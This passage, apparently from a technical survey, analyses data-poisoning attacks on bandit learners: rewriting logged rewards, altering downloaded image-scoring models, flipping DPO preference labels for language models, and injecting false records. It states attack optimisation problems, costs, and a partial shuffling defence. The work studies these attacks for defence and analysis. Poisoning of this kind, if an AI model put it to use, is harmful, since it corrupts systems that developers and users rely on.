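The cheapest attack changes each reward in proportion to its influence on the target context. Write $p_a(x) = X_aV_a^{-1}x$ for the influences of arm a's records on the estimate for context x. If the attack moves the arm's estimate for the target context by $c_a$, it moves the estimate for another context x by

$$c_a\,\frac{p_a(x)^\top p_a(x^*)}{\|p_a(x^*)\|_2^2}.$$

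With a long log of unit vectors spread evenly over all directions, the attack adds approximately $c_ax^*$ to the arm's estimated parameter vector, where $x^*$ is the target's context. The arm's estimated reward for someone with context $x$ therefore changes by about $c_a\,x^\top x^*$, which is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two contexts. The estimate doesn't change if the contexts are at right angles, and if they are opposite, it moves as far as the target's estimate but in the other direction.

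Ma and colleagues always choose the arm with the lowest score for the target context as the target arm. That arm is often among the best for people with opposite contexts, and after the attack the bandit stops choosing it for some of them.

With two arms, the side effect fraction follows from a short calculation that Ma and colleagues don't give. Suppose both arms have many evenly spread records, so that their bonuses are nearly equal and cancel. Let D be the leading arm's estimated parameter vector minus the target arm's. The learner picks the leading arm whenever $x^\top D$ is positive. To make the target arm win at $x^*$ by a tiny margin, the attacker has to remove the part of D that points along $x^*$, which turns D through an angle φ given by

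$$\sin\varphi = \frac{x^{*\top}D}{\|D\|_2}.$$

The attack changes the learner's choice for contexts between the old and new boundaries. These contexts form two opposite wedges, which together contain a fraction φ/π of all contexts. The wedges are thin if the target context lies near the old boundary, where the learner barely preferred the leading arm. If the learner strongly preferred that arm, φ approaches 90 degrees and the attack changes up to half of all choices.

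When the attack uses a tiny margin, the new boundary passes very close to the target context $x^*$, so only about half of the nearest contexts switch to the target arm and the rest keep their old arm. An attacker who wants to force the target arm for a whole group of similar readers needs a larger margin or a separate condition for each reader.

In two dimensions, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees is equally likely when the target context is drawn at random. The side effect fraction is then uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a median of 0.25. Ma and colleagues found a median of 0.249 in simulations with two arms and two dimensions.

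### More arms and more dimensions

Ma and colleagues illustrated side effects by plotting one attack with three arms and two-dimensional contexts. The attack changed the chosen arm for 31.5% of contexts. Its aim was to force the first arm for the target context, where the three arms originally scored −0.419, 0.192 and 1.013. After the attack, they scored 0.290, 0.192 and 0.289, according to Ma's thesis, which adds figures missing from the paper. The attack turned the first arm's parameter vector towards the target context and the third arm's away from it, and left the second unchanged.

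Ma and colleagues then varied the number of arms, using two-dimensional contexts, 2,000 records in each log and the lowest-scoring arm as the target. The median side effect fraction was 0.249 with two arms, 0.317 with 20 and 0.224 with 200. They conclude that the fraction doesn't grow with the number of arms.

In a separate set of simulations with five arms, the median fraction in two dimensions was 0.435, higher than any of these three. The fraction seems to rise and then fall as arms are added. With two arms it can't exceed about one half, but that limit doesn't apply with more arms.

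The number of dimensions had a much larger effect. The table gives Ma and colleagues' medians for five arms, next to the median alignment between two random contexts, ignoring its sign:

| Dimensions | Median alignment | Median side effect fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.435 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The gaps between arms shrink in proportion to 1/√d, and so do the shifts $c_a$ that the attacker needs at the target context. The alignment of two random contexts also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the shift at any other context is smaller than at the target by a factor of about 1/√d, although the gaps there are just as wide. The attack can therefore change only choices between arms that were already nearly tied, and the share of choices close enough to change falls in proportion to 1/√d.

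For five arms and large d, a rough calculation using the typical gaps from the earlier estimate of the effort ratio gives a fraction of about 0.46/√d. This is 0.10 for 20 dimensions and 0.03 for 200, close to the medians in the table. The formula is inaccurate for two dimensions, where the shifts are large enough to affect more than just the close choices.

Ma and colleagues infer that side effects will seldom expose an attack in real applications, because real contexts often have many dimensions. This inference depends on an assumption, made in both the simulations and the calculation, that contexts are equally likely to point in any direction. If people's contexts resemble one another, an attack can change the choices made for many of them, however many dimensions the contexts have.

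### Why two of the Yahoo attacks reached half the visitors

The three attacks on Yahoo's click log, where contexts have six entries, had very different side effects. The table lists the side effect fractions and the number of test visits with the target context. The number of changed visits is based on Ma and colleagues' figure of 163,667 test visits, which may be wrong, but an error wouldn't affect the fractions.

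| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect fraction | 0.539 | 0.075 | 0.504 |
| Test visits with the target context | 5,508 | 106 | 1 |
| Test visits whose article changed | about 88,000 | about 12,000 | about 82,000 |
| False clicks added | 82 | 9 | 19 |

Ma and colleagues report these differences without explaining them. The differences probably arise partly from how Yahoo's researchers built the visitor descriptions. Li and colleagues first fitted a model that predicted clicks from facts about visitors and articles. They used it to estimate how much each visitor liked each category of article, and sorted visitors with similar tastes into five groups. They then gave every visitor a partial membership in all five groups, calculated from the distance to each group's centre and scaled so that the memberships add up to 1.

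The descriptions have no negative entries and their sixth entry is always 1, so any two have an inner product of at least 1. No description is longer than √2, so the alignment between any two is at least 0.5. In the simulations, by contrast, half of all pairs had negative alignment, and a typical value in six dimensions would be about 0.4 or −0.4.

High alignment alone doesn't guarantee large side effects, because the formula $c_a\,x^\top x^*$ holds only for evenly spread contexts. Suppose each visitor belonged wholly to one group and an article had 80 records from each group. Visitors from different groups would still have an alignment of 0.5. With λ = 1, however, the smallest successful attack on one group would move the article's estimate for another group only about 0.4% as much as its estimate for the targeted group, because the learner would have enough data to estimate each group separately.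 Yahoo's visitors belong partly to several groups, which makes the groups harder to separate.

Because the contexts include a constant entry, ordinary least squares would make the average estimated reward over an article's own records equal to their average recorded reward. With about 400 records for each article, the ridge penalty changes this little. The 82 false clicks therefore raised the target article's average estimated reward by about 0.2, the 19 by about 0.05 and the nine by about 0.02. In the simulations, contexts had no constant entry and pointed in all directions, so increases for some people roughly cancelled decreases for others.

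Only about 3% of displays in this log led to a click, so the articles' click rates probably differed little. Raising the worst article's estimated rate by 0.05 for all visitors could put it first for many of them. But the increase varied between visitors, because the false clicks went to those who resembled the target. That may be why even an average increase of 0.2 left 46% of choices unchanged.

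Ranking the three attacks by side effect fraction gives the same order as ranking them by these average increases, but three attacks are too few to establish the cause. The attack on the middle context also promoted article No. 3 instead of No. 8, and No. 3 may have been further behind for most visitors.

### Keeping selected choices unchanged

An attacker could try to limit side effects by adding conditions to the quadratic programme. These work like the conditions for extra target contexts, except that they protect an existing choice. For a context $x_j$ whose original arm is $a_j$, the attacker requires

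$$x_j^\top\hat\theta_{a_j} + \alpha_{a_j}\|x_j\|_{V_{a_j}^{-1}} \ \ge\ x_j^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha_a\|x_j\|_{V_a^{-1}} + \kappa \quad\text{for every } a\neq a_j,$$

where $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ is short for $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$ and κ is a small margin that rules out ties. These conditions are linear in the reward changes, so the problem stays convex. Each protected context adds K − 1 of them, or 19 for Yahoo's 20 articles.

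A protected choice that the original attack would have left alone, with a lead of at least κ, costs nothing extra. For the others, the attacker can always consider a stricter rule that freezes every arm's estimate for the protected context. This gives an upper limit on the cost when κ is no larger than the original lead. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the influence vectors $p_a(x^*)$ and $p_a(x_j)$, freezing one context multiplies the squared size of the changes to that arm's rewards by

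$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

When contexts are evenly spread, ρ equals the alignment. Protecting someone whose alignment with the target is 0.5 adds at most a third to the squared size of the attack. At an alignment of 0.9, the squared size could be five times as large as without that protection, and at 0.99 fifty times. Separating the target from near neighbours therefore takes a much larger attack than separating the target from distant people.

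Protecting more contexts requires a larger attack. If an attacker freezes the estimates for q random contexts in d dimensions, the attack's squared size grows by a factor of roughly d/(d − q), so freezing 100 contexts in 200 dimensions would about double it. In Yahoo's data, the constant entry equals the sum of the five memberships, so only five of the six numbers are independent. Freezing the estimates for five independent contexts therefore fixes every visitor's estimates, including the target's.

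Protecting a few people can also increase the side effects on everyone else. The attack has to shift the arm's parameter vector further, in another direction, to leave one person's estimate unchanged and still move the target's by the same amount. With evenly spread contexts and an alignment of 0.9, the shift would be up to 2.3 times as long and could change choices that the original attack did not.

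Minimizing the side effect fraction is harder, because the attacker must decide which choices to let change. With a sample of 1,000 contexts, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of contexts to protect. The attacker could instead add a penalty for how far each originally chosen arm falls below the new best arm. This keeps the problem convex but only approximates the number of changed choices. If rewards must remain whole clicks, even protecting a fixed set of contexts requires a search through combinations, as it does with several target contexts.

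No one seems to have published a test of such constraints on a contextual bandit. In 2018, Ma and colleagues left open how an attacker might minimize side effects, and Ma's thesis repeated the question unchanged in 2021. Yang and colleagues' 2026 overview of attacks on linear contextual bandits mentions none designed to limit side effects.

The closest work is another chapter of Ma's thesis, about a reinforcement learner whose choices also affect which situation, or state, it faces next. The learner keeps a table of the average reward for each action in each state. The attacker alters stored rewards and specifies a target action for every state, so the attacker could keep the learner's choice in a state unchanged by specifying the original action. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues similarly require a successful online attack to make the target policy optimal in every state the learner can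 reach.

Ma proves that the offline attack is always possible in the tabular case if the log contains every action in every state. The thesis also bounds how much the attacker must change the rewards, using the largest amount by which any target action falls short of the required lead. A state whose original action already leads by the margin has no shortfall, so keeping that action doesn't raise the bound. The thesis's smallest example changes the action in both of its states, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could leave other states alone.

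This guarantee doesn't extend to linear bandits, because reward estimates for different people depend on the same parameters. Suppose a site represents readers on the political left as (−1, 1), on the right as (1, 1) and in the centre as (0, 1). An attacker wants centrists to see article A while readers at both ends keep seeing B. Each article's estimated reward for a centrist is the average of its estimates for the two ends. If the two articles have equal bonuses for each kind of reader, B must also lead in the centre whenever it leads at both ends, so no change to the rewards can produce the outcome the attacker wants.

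## Other learners, altered reward models and preference labels

So far, the learner has combined a linear model with a UCB score, and the attacker has rewritten stored rewards. Later work changes the learner, what the attacker alters, or both. Liu and Shroff attack learners that ignore the context, including some that choose randomly. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) alter the program that computes the rewards. Yang and colleagues flip the human judgements that language models learn from. Each attack relies on a quantity in the learner's calculation that is linear in the attacker's changes.

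### Learners that ignore the context

A bandit without contexts estimates an arm's reward by averaging that arm's recorded rewards. This is the earlier linear model with every context set to 1 and no ridge penalty. If arm a has $m_a$ records, each has an influence of $1/m_a$ on the average. The smallest attack that moves the average by c changes each of the arm's rewards by c and has a squared size of $m_a c^2$.

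The simplest such learner, epsilon-greedy, picks an arm at random with some probability and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average. Let $\bar y_a$ be arm a's average before the attack and $\bar\Delta_a$ the average change to its rewards. The attacker solves

$$\min\ \sum_a\|\Delta_a\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar y_{a^*}+\bar\Delta_{a^*} \ \ge\ \bar y_a+\bar\Delta_a+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } a\neq a^*,$$

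where ε is the attacker's margin, as before, and has nothing to do with the learner's name. For a UCB learner, Liu and Shroff add each arm's exploration bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/m_a}$, to its average, where t is the round and σ measures the noise. The bonus depends on how often the arm appears in the log and not on its rewards, so both problems are quadratic programmes.

Both programmes always have a solution if every arm appears in the log and rewards can take any value. The attacker can leave the target arm's rewards alone and subtract a constant from each rival's rewards until its score is low enough. The obstacle that Ma and colleagues identified, a log with no influence on the target context, can't arise when everyone has the same context. (The published proof calls the set of successful changes compact, which is wrong, because a rival's rewards can fall without limit. A smallest attack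 exists anyway, because the set is closed and the sum of squares grows with the changes.)

The attacker has to read and rewrite the stored rewards and know which algorithm will use them. The paper's online attack doesn't require knowing the algorithm. Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker doesn't need to know how often the learner explores, since the exploration rate doesn't appear in the programme. The same programme works against explore-then-commit learners, which try every arm equally often before committing to the one with the highest average, so an attack just before the commitment determines every later choice.

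### Why the learner's own log is cheap to attack

Liu and Shroff tested these attacks on simulated bandits with five arms. The target arm had an expected reward of 0, the others' were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Each learner ran for 1,000 rounds, and the attacker then altered its log with a margin of 0.001. All the attacks succeeded in 1,000 trials.

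| Learner | How it picks an arm | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Highest average, with occasional random picks | Under 10% |
| UCB | Highest average plus bonus | Under 2% |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw | Under 5% |

The epsilon-greedy learner explored with probability 1/t in round t, so after 1,000 rounds a successful attack made it pick the target arm with a probability of about 99.9%.

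These ratios are far below the 26% that Ma and colleagues found, mainly because the learners gathered their own logs. An epsilon-greedy learner that explores at this rate makes only about seven or eight random picks in 1,000 rounds, so a poor arm may have one or two records. Suppose the best arm averages 0.8 and the target has two records averaging 0. Raising both records by 0.8 is a change of length 1.13. The whole reward vector has a length of about 25, so the effort ratio is about 4.5%. If the log instead had 200 records for each of five arms, with averages of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the smallest attack would have a ratio of about 53%.

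Attacking UCB logs takes even smaller reward changes because the learner keeps its arms' scores close together. An arm's bonus grows until the learner tries the arm again. After 1,000 rounds, a target arm with a single record and an average reward of 0 would score about 0.79. A leading arm with an average of 0.8 and nearly all the other records would score about 0.83, so the attacker would have to raise the target's single reward by only about 0.04.

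The epsilon-greedy attack can be easy to detect even when its effort ratio is small. In the example, the attacker changes the target arm's only two rewards by eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who looked only at that arm's records could easily notice the change.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the method that Oralytics used, makes the attacker's condition harder to write down. The learner draws a value from its posterior distribution for each arm's mean reward and picks the arm with the highest draw. With normally distributed noise, arm a's draw has mean $\bar y_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m_a}$. The probability that the learner picks the target arm is an integral over all the draws, with no simple formula.

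Liu and Shroff avoid the integral with a union bound: the probability that at least one rival beats the target is at most the sum of the probabilities that each rival does. The attacker then requires

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y_a-\bar y_{a^*}}{\sigma\sqrt{1/m_a+1/m_{a^*}}}\right)\le\delta,$$

where the averages are those after the attack, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the probability of failure that the attacker tolerates. The function Φ is convex below zero, so the condition is convex once the target's average is the highest. Any log that satisfies it makes the learner pick the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The resulting attack may be larger than necessary, because the sum counts cases where several rivals beat the target more than once.

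A stricter version divides the tolerated failure probability δ equally among the rival arms, which turns the condition into a set of linear ones. With five arms and δ = 0.05, the target's average must exceed each rival's by at least 2.24 standard deviations of the difference between their draws. This version also extends to contexts, although Liu and Shroff don't work that out. If each arm has its own linear model and the noise level is a fixed setting, the standard deviation of a draw depends only on the logged contexts. The required lead is then a constant, like a difference between exploration bonuses, so the attack is again a quadratic programme.

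The formula above differs from the one Liu and Shroff published, which divides the mean of each draw by σ² and so has σ³ where the standard method has σ. With σ = 0.1, this makes the required lead 100 times too small. For a target with two records and one serious rival, the correct lead is about 0.12 instead of 0.001. If their simulations used the published formula, the ratios for Thompson sampling are too low for the standard method. The error is probably modest, because the attacker in the earlier example would have to raise the target's average by about 0.92 instead of 0.80.

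### Altering the model that computes the rewards

In the attacks so far, someone edits recorded rewards such as clicks. Some learners instead compute their rewards with another program. For example, developers who want to find the best of several image generators can treat each generator as an arm and use a scoring model to turn each image it produces into a reward. To save money, they can generate the images once and run the bandit on the stored images.

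Hosseini and colleagues study an attacker who changes the scoring model's weights, not the images, before the bandit starts. Developers often download such models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them, so an attacker could publish an altered copy there. This attack doesn't require access to the computer that runs the bandit, so Hosseini and colleagues consider it more realistic than tampering with rewards there. But the attacker must know the algorithm, the stored images and the order in which the bandit will read them. If the developers keep their images private, the attacker can't calculate the attack.

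In the simplest version, each stored sample is a vector X of d numbers and its reward is $w^\top X$, where w is the vector of weights. The attacker replaces w with w + h and wants the learner to follow a chosen sequence of arms for T rounds. Suppose this sequence calls for arm i in round t. Let $S_{i,t}$ be the average of the samples from arm i that the learner has read by then, and $N_{i,t}$ their number. The attacker solves

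$$\min_h\ \|h\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w+h)^\top(S_{i,t}-S_{j,t})\ >\ \sqrt{2\ln t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{j,t}}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{i,t}}}\right)$$

for every rival j and every round after the learner has tried each of the K arms once. The chosen sequence fixes the counts and averages in advance, so the conditions are linear in h and this too is a quadratic programme. It has one unknown for each weight, whereas the programme of Ma and colleagues has one for each record. The attacker can't set rewards separately, because changing one weight can change the reward of every sample.

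There are (T − K)(K − 1) conditions, and Hosseini and colleagues claim that the attacker can always satisfy them if d is larger than this number. For three arms and 100 rounds, d would have to exceed 194. Their proof relies on the vectors in the conditions being linearly independent, but they are not when there are three or more arms and more than a few rounds. In this example, all 194 vectors are linear combinations of the 99 samples read before the last choice, so at most 99 of them can be independent.

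The result still holds by a different argument, which requires only d ≥ T − 1. If the samples read before the last choice are linearly independent, the attacker can find weights that give each sample any reward. The attacker can then choose the rewards so that the sooner the learner should pick an arm again, the higher that arm's average is, with gaps too large for the bonuses to overcome. This argument requires samples from continuous distributions. Hosseini and colleagues assume only that the samples vary in every direction. A discrete distribution can meet that assumption and still produce the same sample twice, in which case the samples are not linearly independent.

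### Why more dimensions allow a smaller change

Hosseini and colleagues also give an upper bound on the size of the smallest change:

$$\|h\|_2\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{T^3\,\ln T\,\ln d}{K\,d}}\right).$$

For a fixed number of arms and rounds, this shrinks like 1/√d, apart from the logarithm. The bound holds when d is at least KT, each coordinate of a sample varies independently with variance 1, and w and every arm's average sample have length 1. The best arm has an expected reward of 1 and the others 0.

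The 1/√d factor arises because a sample with d such coordinates has length about √d, so a small change of weights in the direction of one sample changes that sample's reward by about √d times the length of the change. The published proof depends on the same false independence claim, but for normally distributed samples the argument that repairs the feasibility result also gives the 1/√d rate, with a different dependence on T.

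The bound is of little use at practical sizes. With three arms and 100 rounds, and assuming the hidden constant is 1, it falls below the length of w only at about 26 million dimensions. Hosseini and colleagues simulated three arms and 100 rounds and found that the required change shrank quickly as the dimension d rose. Their simulations are better evidence than the theorem for the effect at ordinary dimensions.

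Such small changes work by exploiting chance variation in the stored samples. To raise another arm's expected reward above the best arm's, the attacker would have to close a gap of 1. The average samples of two arms are at most 2 apart, so this takes a change of length at least 1/2, whatever the dimension. A much smaller change can reverse the ranking only on the samples the attacker has seen. Under these assumptions, the altered model would still rank the arms correctly given enough new samples, so developers could check a surprising result by generating new images.

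### Tests on image scorers and a partial defence

Most attackers don't need to steer every choice, so Hosseini and colleagues also give a faster method that only keeps the learner away from the best arm. It steps through the log and, in each round where the best arm would be chosen, adds a condition that the second-placed arm must score higher. In simulations of up to 100,000 rounds, the number of conditions grew roughly with log T, probably because UCB returns to an arm that looks inferior only about log T times.

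Real scoring models are neural networks, whose output isn't linear in their weights. The attack replaces the network with a linear approximation around its current weights, which theory supports for very wide networks. In simulations with one hidden layer and 100 rounds, the attack succeeded every time when the layer had more than 750 units. These results don't guarantee that it would succeed against a particular public model.

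Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on two public scorers. ImageReward measures how well an image matches its prompt, and LAION's aesthetic predictor measures how attractive it is. For each of 30 prompts, they generated 100 images with each of five image generators. They altered only a small part of each scorer's weights. For about 80% of prompts, the attack's success rate was between 90% and 100%. In one example, the bandit consistently preferred Stable Diffusion 3 before the attack but preferred another generator, Openjourney, afterward.

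As a baseline for these rates, the measured success rate in a separate simulation was about 25% with the original weights, so the learner sometimes avoids the best arm without any attack. Random changes to the weights, even large ones, left the rate at about 25%, which shows that the attacker has to choose the direction of the change carefully. The method also succeeded in simulations against two learners designed to resist corrupted rewards. Those learners assume that corruption is limited, but an altered scorer can change every reward.

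Hosseini and colleagues propose shuffling part of the log before the bandit reads it as a defence. The attacker has calculated the running averages for one order, and shuffling changes them. Shuffling half the log greatly reduced the attack's success rate, and shuffling three quarters reduced it more than shuffling one quarter, but Hosseini and colleagues call the defence partial.

They don't test it against an attacker who expects the shuffle. That attacker could target each arm's average reward over the entire log, which shuffling doesn't change. Making one arm's average the highest takes only K − 1 conditions, and the attacker could widen the margin to allow for fluctuations early in the run.

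### Flipping preference labels

Developers often train language models on human preferences. A person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model on a stored set of these comparisons to make the preferred answers more likely. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can reverse some of the preference labels but can't write new prompts, answers or comparisons.

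This resembles the bandit problem in that the prompt is a context, the possible answers are arms, and the label is feedback about the answers shown. The learner retrains on a fixed log, which has no labels for answers that weren't shown. The closest bandit is a duelling bandit, which picks two arms at a time and learns only which one won. But DPO has no exploration bonus, one parameter vector determines the probabilities of all answers, and the trained model samples its answers from those probabilities.

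The mathematics is also similar. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the probability of answer a to prompt s is proportional to $\exp(\psi(s,a)^\top\theta)$, where ψ is a known list of features and θ is the vector the learner trains. For comparison i, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let the label $o_i$ be 1 if the person preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The learner minimizes

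$$\sum_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{-o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta-\theta_0)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model's parameter vector and β and λ are positive settings. Training ends where the gradient of this function, its vector of slopes, is zero.

Yang and colleagues prove that flipping label i adds the vector $v_i=o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$ to the gradient, whatever the value of θ. Let $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the logistic function, and let $z=o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$. Comparison i contributes $-\sigma(-z)v_i$ to the gradient before the flip and $\sigma(z)v_i$ after it. The difference is $v_i$ because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. Ridge regression has the same property because raising a logged reward by one shifts the gradient by a fixed multiple of that record's context.

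To make the learner arrive at a target vector $\theta^\dagger$, the attacker calculates the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the original function at that point and looks for flips that cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} v_i=-g^\dagger.$$

If the flips leave a gradient remainder of length r, the trained parameters are at most r/λ from the target. Reaching target parameters is harder than forcing one arm for one context, and deciding whether any set of flips can do it is NP-hard in general. An attacker who only wanted a model to prefer a chosen answer for one prompt could pick whichever of many suitable parameter vectors was easiest to reach. Yang and colleagues don't study this case.

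They prove limits on what a few flips can do. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2/(2\beta)$ flips. No attack with k flips can succeed exactly if

$$\|g^\dagger\|_2>\sqrt{k}\,\|V\|_2,$$

where V is the matrix with the $v_i$ as its columns and $\|V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Failing this test doesn't show that an attack exists.

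Yang and colleagues give two methods for choosing which labels to flip. One searches a lattice, a regular grid of points built from the $v_i$, and becomes slow as the number of comparisons grows. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly flips the label whose vector lines up best with what remains of the gradient. They prove that the greedy method finds the right flips if there are few of them and the vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

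The researchers tested both methods on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, representing each answer as a 768-number vector from a small language model. With 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven flips. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method about 0.0001 seconds. With 401 comparisons and ten flips, the greedy method did better when the researchers had selected comparisons whose vectors differed more. The method worked to some extent beyond what its theorem guaranteed, which was success for at most two flips on those comparisons.

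In every test, however, Yang and colleagues chose the flips at random and then set the target to whatever those flips would produce, so a solution always existed. The tests don't show how often an attacker could reach a target chosen for some other purpose.

No test had more comparisons than features either. Without more comparisons than features, the vectors $v_i$ are normally linearly independent, so the equation has at most one solution even if fractions of a flip are allowed. Ordinary linear algebra would then find the hidden flips without any search. The computationally hard case is a dataset with more comparisons than features, such as the 20,000 comparisons from which the researchers drew their samples.

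The attacker in this model needs permission to edit labels, must have a copy of the comparisons, and must fully know the features and training settings. The experiments retrained only the simplified model on fixed features, not a language model that writes answers. In a neural language model, the shift caused by flipping a label depends on the current parameters. Solving the equation would then make the gradient zero at the target, but training might end somewhere else.

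## False records, and how long a forced choice lasts

After retraining on an altered log, the learner resumes recording real rewards, and the next retraining uses those as well. Ma and colleagues guarantee the forced choice for the target context only until that next retraining. Whether it lasts longer depends on how fast genuine records outweigh the altered ones, and on which arms those genuine records are for.

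### One failure ends the effect

In the example with two arms and eight records, the smallest attack left both arms with an estimated reward of about 0.375 for the context (1, 0), with B slightly ahead. If we ignore the exploration bonuses for now, the learner picks B for the next person with this context. If B fails, the log gains a reward of 0. B's rewards for this context still add up to 1.5, but the learner now divides them by 5 instead of 4, so B's estimate falls to 0.3. A's estimate stays at 0.375 because the learner hasn't picked A, so the learner goes back to A at the next update.

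An attacker who expects n failures can allow for them in advance by requiring that B still lead after n more rewards of 0. Write k for (4 + n)/4. The smallest attack then lowers A's three successes from 1 to 1/(1 + k²), raises B's three failures from 0 to k/(1 + k²), and has a squared size of

$$\frac{3k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

| Failures of B that the attack survives | A's rewards after the attack | B's rewards after the attack | Squared size |
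|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 2.88 |

Surviving four failures therefore raises the squared size of the attack from 1.5 to 2.4. However many failures the attacker allows for, it stays below 3, the value for an attack that erases all of A's successes. The longer the choice has to last, the more the attacker relies on making A look bad, because each time the learner picks B, a real reward dilutes B's falsely raised rewards, while A's falsely lowered ones keep their full effect as long as the learner avoids A.

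The exploration bonus removes most of this advantage. As the learner keeps picking B, B's estimate moves towards its true expected reward and its bonus shrinks towards zero, while A's score stays where the attack left it. The forced choice of B can outlast any amount of genuine data only if A's score, including its bonus, is below B's true expected reward. In this example A's bonus is α/2, or 1.18 with the LinUCB formula and δ = 0.05. If the rewards are clicks, B's true click rate can't exceed 1, so the learner must eventually try A again, whatever rewards the attacker wrote into the log. The attacker can lower A's bonus by adding false records of A, but not by editing rewards.

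### False records before the learner starts

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues analyse an attacker who can add records but can't edit genuine ones. Their learner ignores contexts and has a warm start, meaning that it begins with a log of earlier choices and rewards. Before deployment, the attacker reads this log and adds false records, each with a reward that the system could have received. The attacker has no access after deployment, when all new feedback is genuine.

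The attacker knows the algorithm, the range of possible rewards, and T, the total number of records at the end of the run, including false ones. In the strictest version of the goal, the learner must pick the target arm in every round after deployment, with probability at least 1 − δ, and the fraction of the T records that are false must approach zero as T grows.

The learner uses the UCB rule that Liu and Shroff attacked, with a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N}$ for an arm with N records in round t. This bonus rises slowly while the learner doesn't pull an arm, so the learner may still choose a rival later even if it looks poor at deployment. To prevent this, the attacker adds records with the lowest possible reward to every rival and the highest possible reward to the target.

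The hardest target is one whose true average is very near the lowest possible reward. Suppose the attacker wants to keep its average at a height ρ above that minimum until the end, and let R be the distance between the lowest and highest rewards. By then the target has almost T genuine records, which contribute next to nothing to its average, so the attacker needs about Tρ/R false records of praise. No rival's average can fall below the minimum. The attacker therefore has to bring each rival's bonus down to about ρ, which takes about $9\sigma^2\ln T/\rho^2$ records. For K arms, the total is about

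$$\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

Raising ρ by 1% adds about 1% to the praise for the target and takes about 2% off the criticism of the rivals. At the cheapest ρ these two changes cancel, so the praise must be twice as large as the criticism. This is the reason for the 2:1 split. The total number of false records is then about

$$3\left(\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\,T^2\ln T}{4R^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

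which is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Zeng and colleagues also prove that no attack of this type can do much better. When T is large, every attack that achieves the strict goal needs at least this many records, apart from a factor approaching 1, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/T. Any attack that comes close to this minimum must also use about two thirds of its false records on the target.

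The ratio depends on how the learner explores. The attack on Thompson sampling has the same 2:1 ratio, because the spread of the learner's random draws also shrinks with the square root of the number of records. An epsilon-greedy learner tries rival arms at random no matter how many records they have. False records can't stop this, and only have to outweigh the good rewards that the random picks might bring. The number of false records required is proportional to 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ², which makes the best ratio 1:1.

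If the target's true average is well above the minimum, genuine feedback keeps its estimate high and the attack needs far fewer false records: one for the target and a total of order K log T for the rivals. But the attacker has to be confident that the target is that good, and the construction uses a cautious lower estimate based on the genuine log. With ten arms, five genuine records each, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the allowance for uncertainty is 1.97, almost twice the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. An attacker following the construction would then treat even a very popular target as worthless and add the larger number of false records.

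### The MovieLens test

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack with film ratings from MovieLens. They counted a rating of four stars or more as a reward of 1 and anything lower as 0, and used each film's share of high ratings as its probability of a reward of 1. The target was *Glitter*, with a share of 11/669, or 1.6%. Its rivals were the films with the most ratings. The learner started with five genuine records for each film. The rewards in these records, like all later rewards, were drawn at random from these probabilities.

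UCB picked *Glitter* in every round after deployment, in every repetition and for every run length and number of films they tried. For comparison, they ran an attack that stays active throughout the run and sets the reward to zero whenever the learner picks another film. Under this attack, the learner still chose other films almost half the time, even with a million rounds. The other films then average zero, only 0.016 below *Glitter*, so UCB needs a huge number of records to tell *Glitter* apart from them.

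The successful attack is small only in that its share of the records shrinks as T grows. For ten films and a million records, the formula above gives about 124,000 false records, roughly an eighth of the total. About 82,000 of them are good ratings for *Glitter*, and each rival gets about 4,600 bad ones. The learner starts from a log with only 50 genuine records, so more than 99.9% of that log would be false. With ten million records, the false share would fall to about 6%, but the attacker would have to add about 600,000 false records.

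This test therefore resembles an attack that fabricates nearly all of a new system's history more than one that adds a few records to an established log. The theory has the same limitation because it assumes that the number of genuine records per arm stays bounded as T grows. Zeng and colleagues note that a larger genuine log would make the averages harder to shift but would also shrink the bonuses that the attacker has to overcome. Nobody has worked out which effect would dominate. Their learner also uses every record in the log without filtering or auditing.

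### Attacks that continue while the learner runs

An attacker who keeps access to the system can respond as the learner gathers genuine data. The simplest method is to corrupt the reward whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target. Garcelon and colleagues replace each of these rewards with random noise that averages zero. In their model, all true expected rewards are positive, so the target soon looks best for every context. The learner then picks the other arms less and less often, so the attacker seldom has to act.

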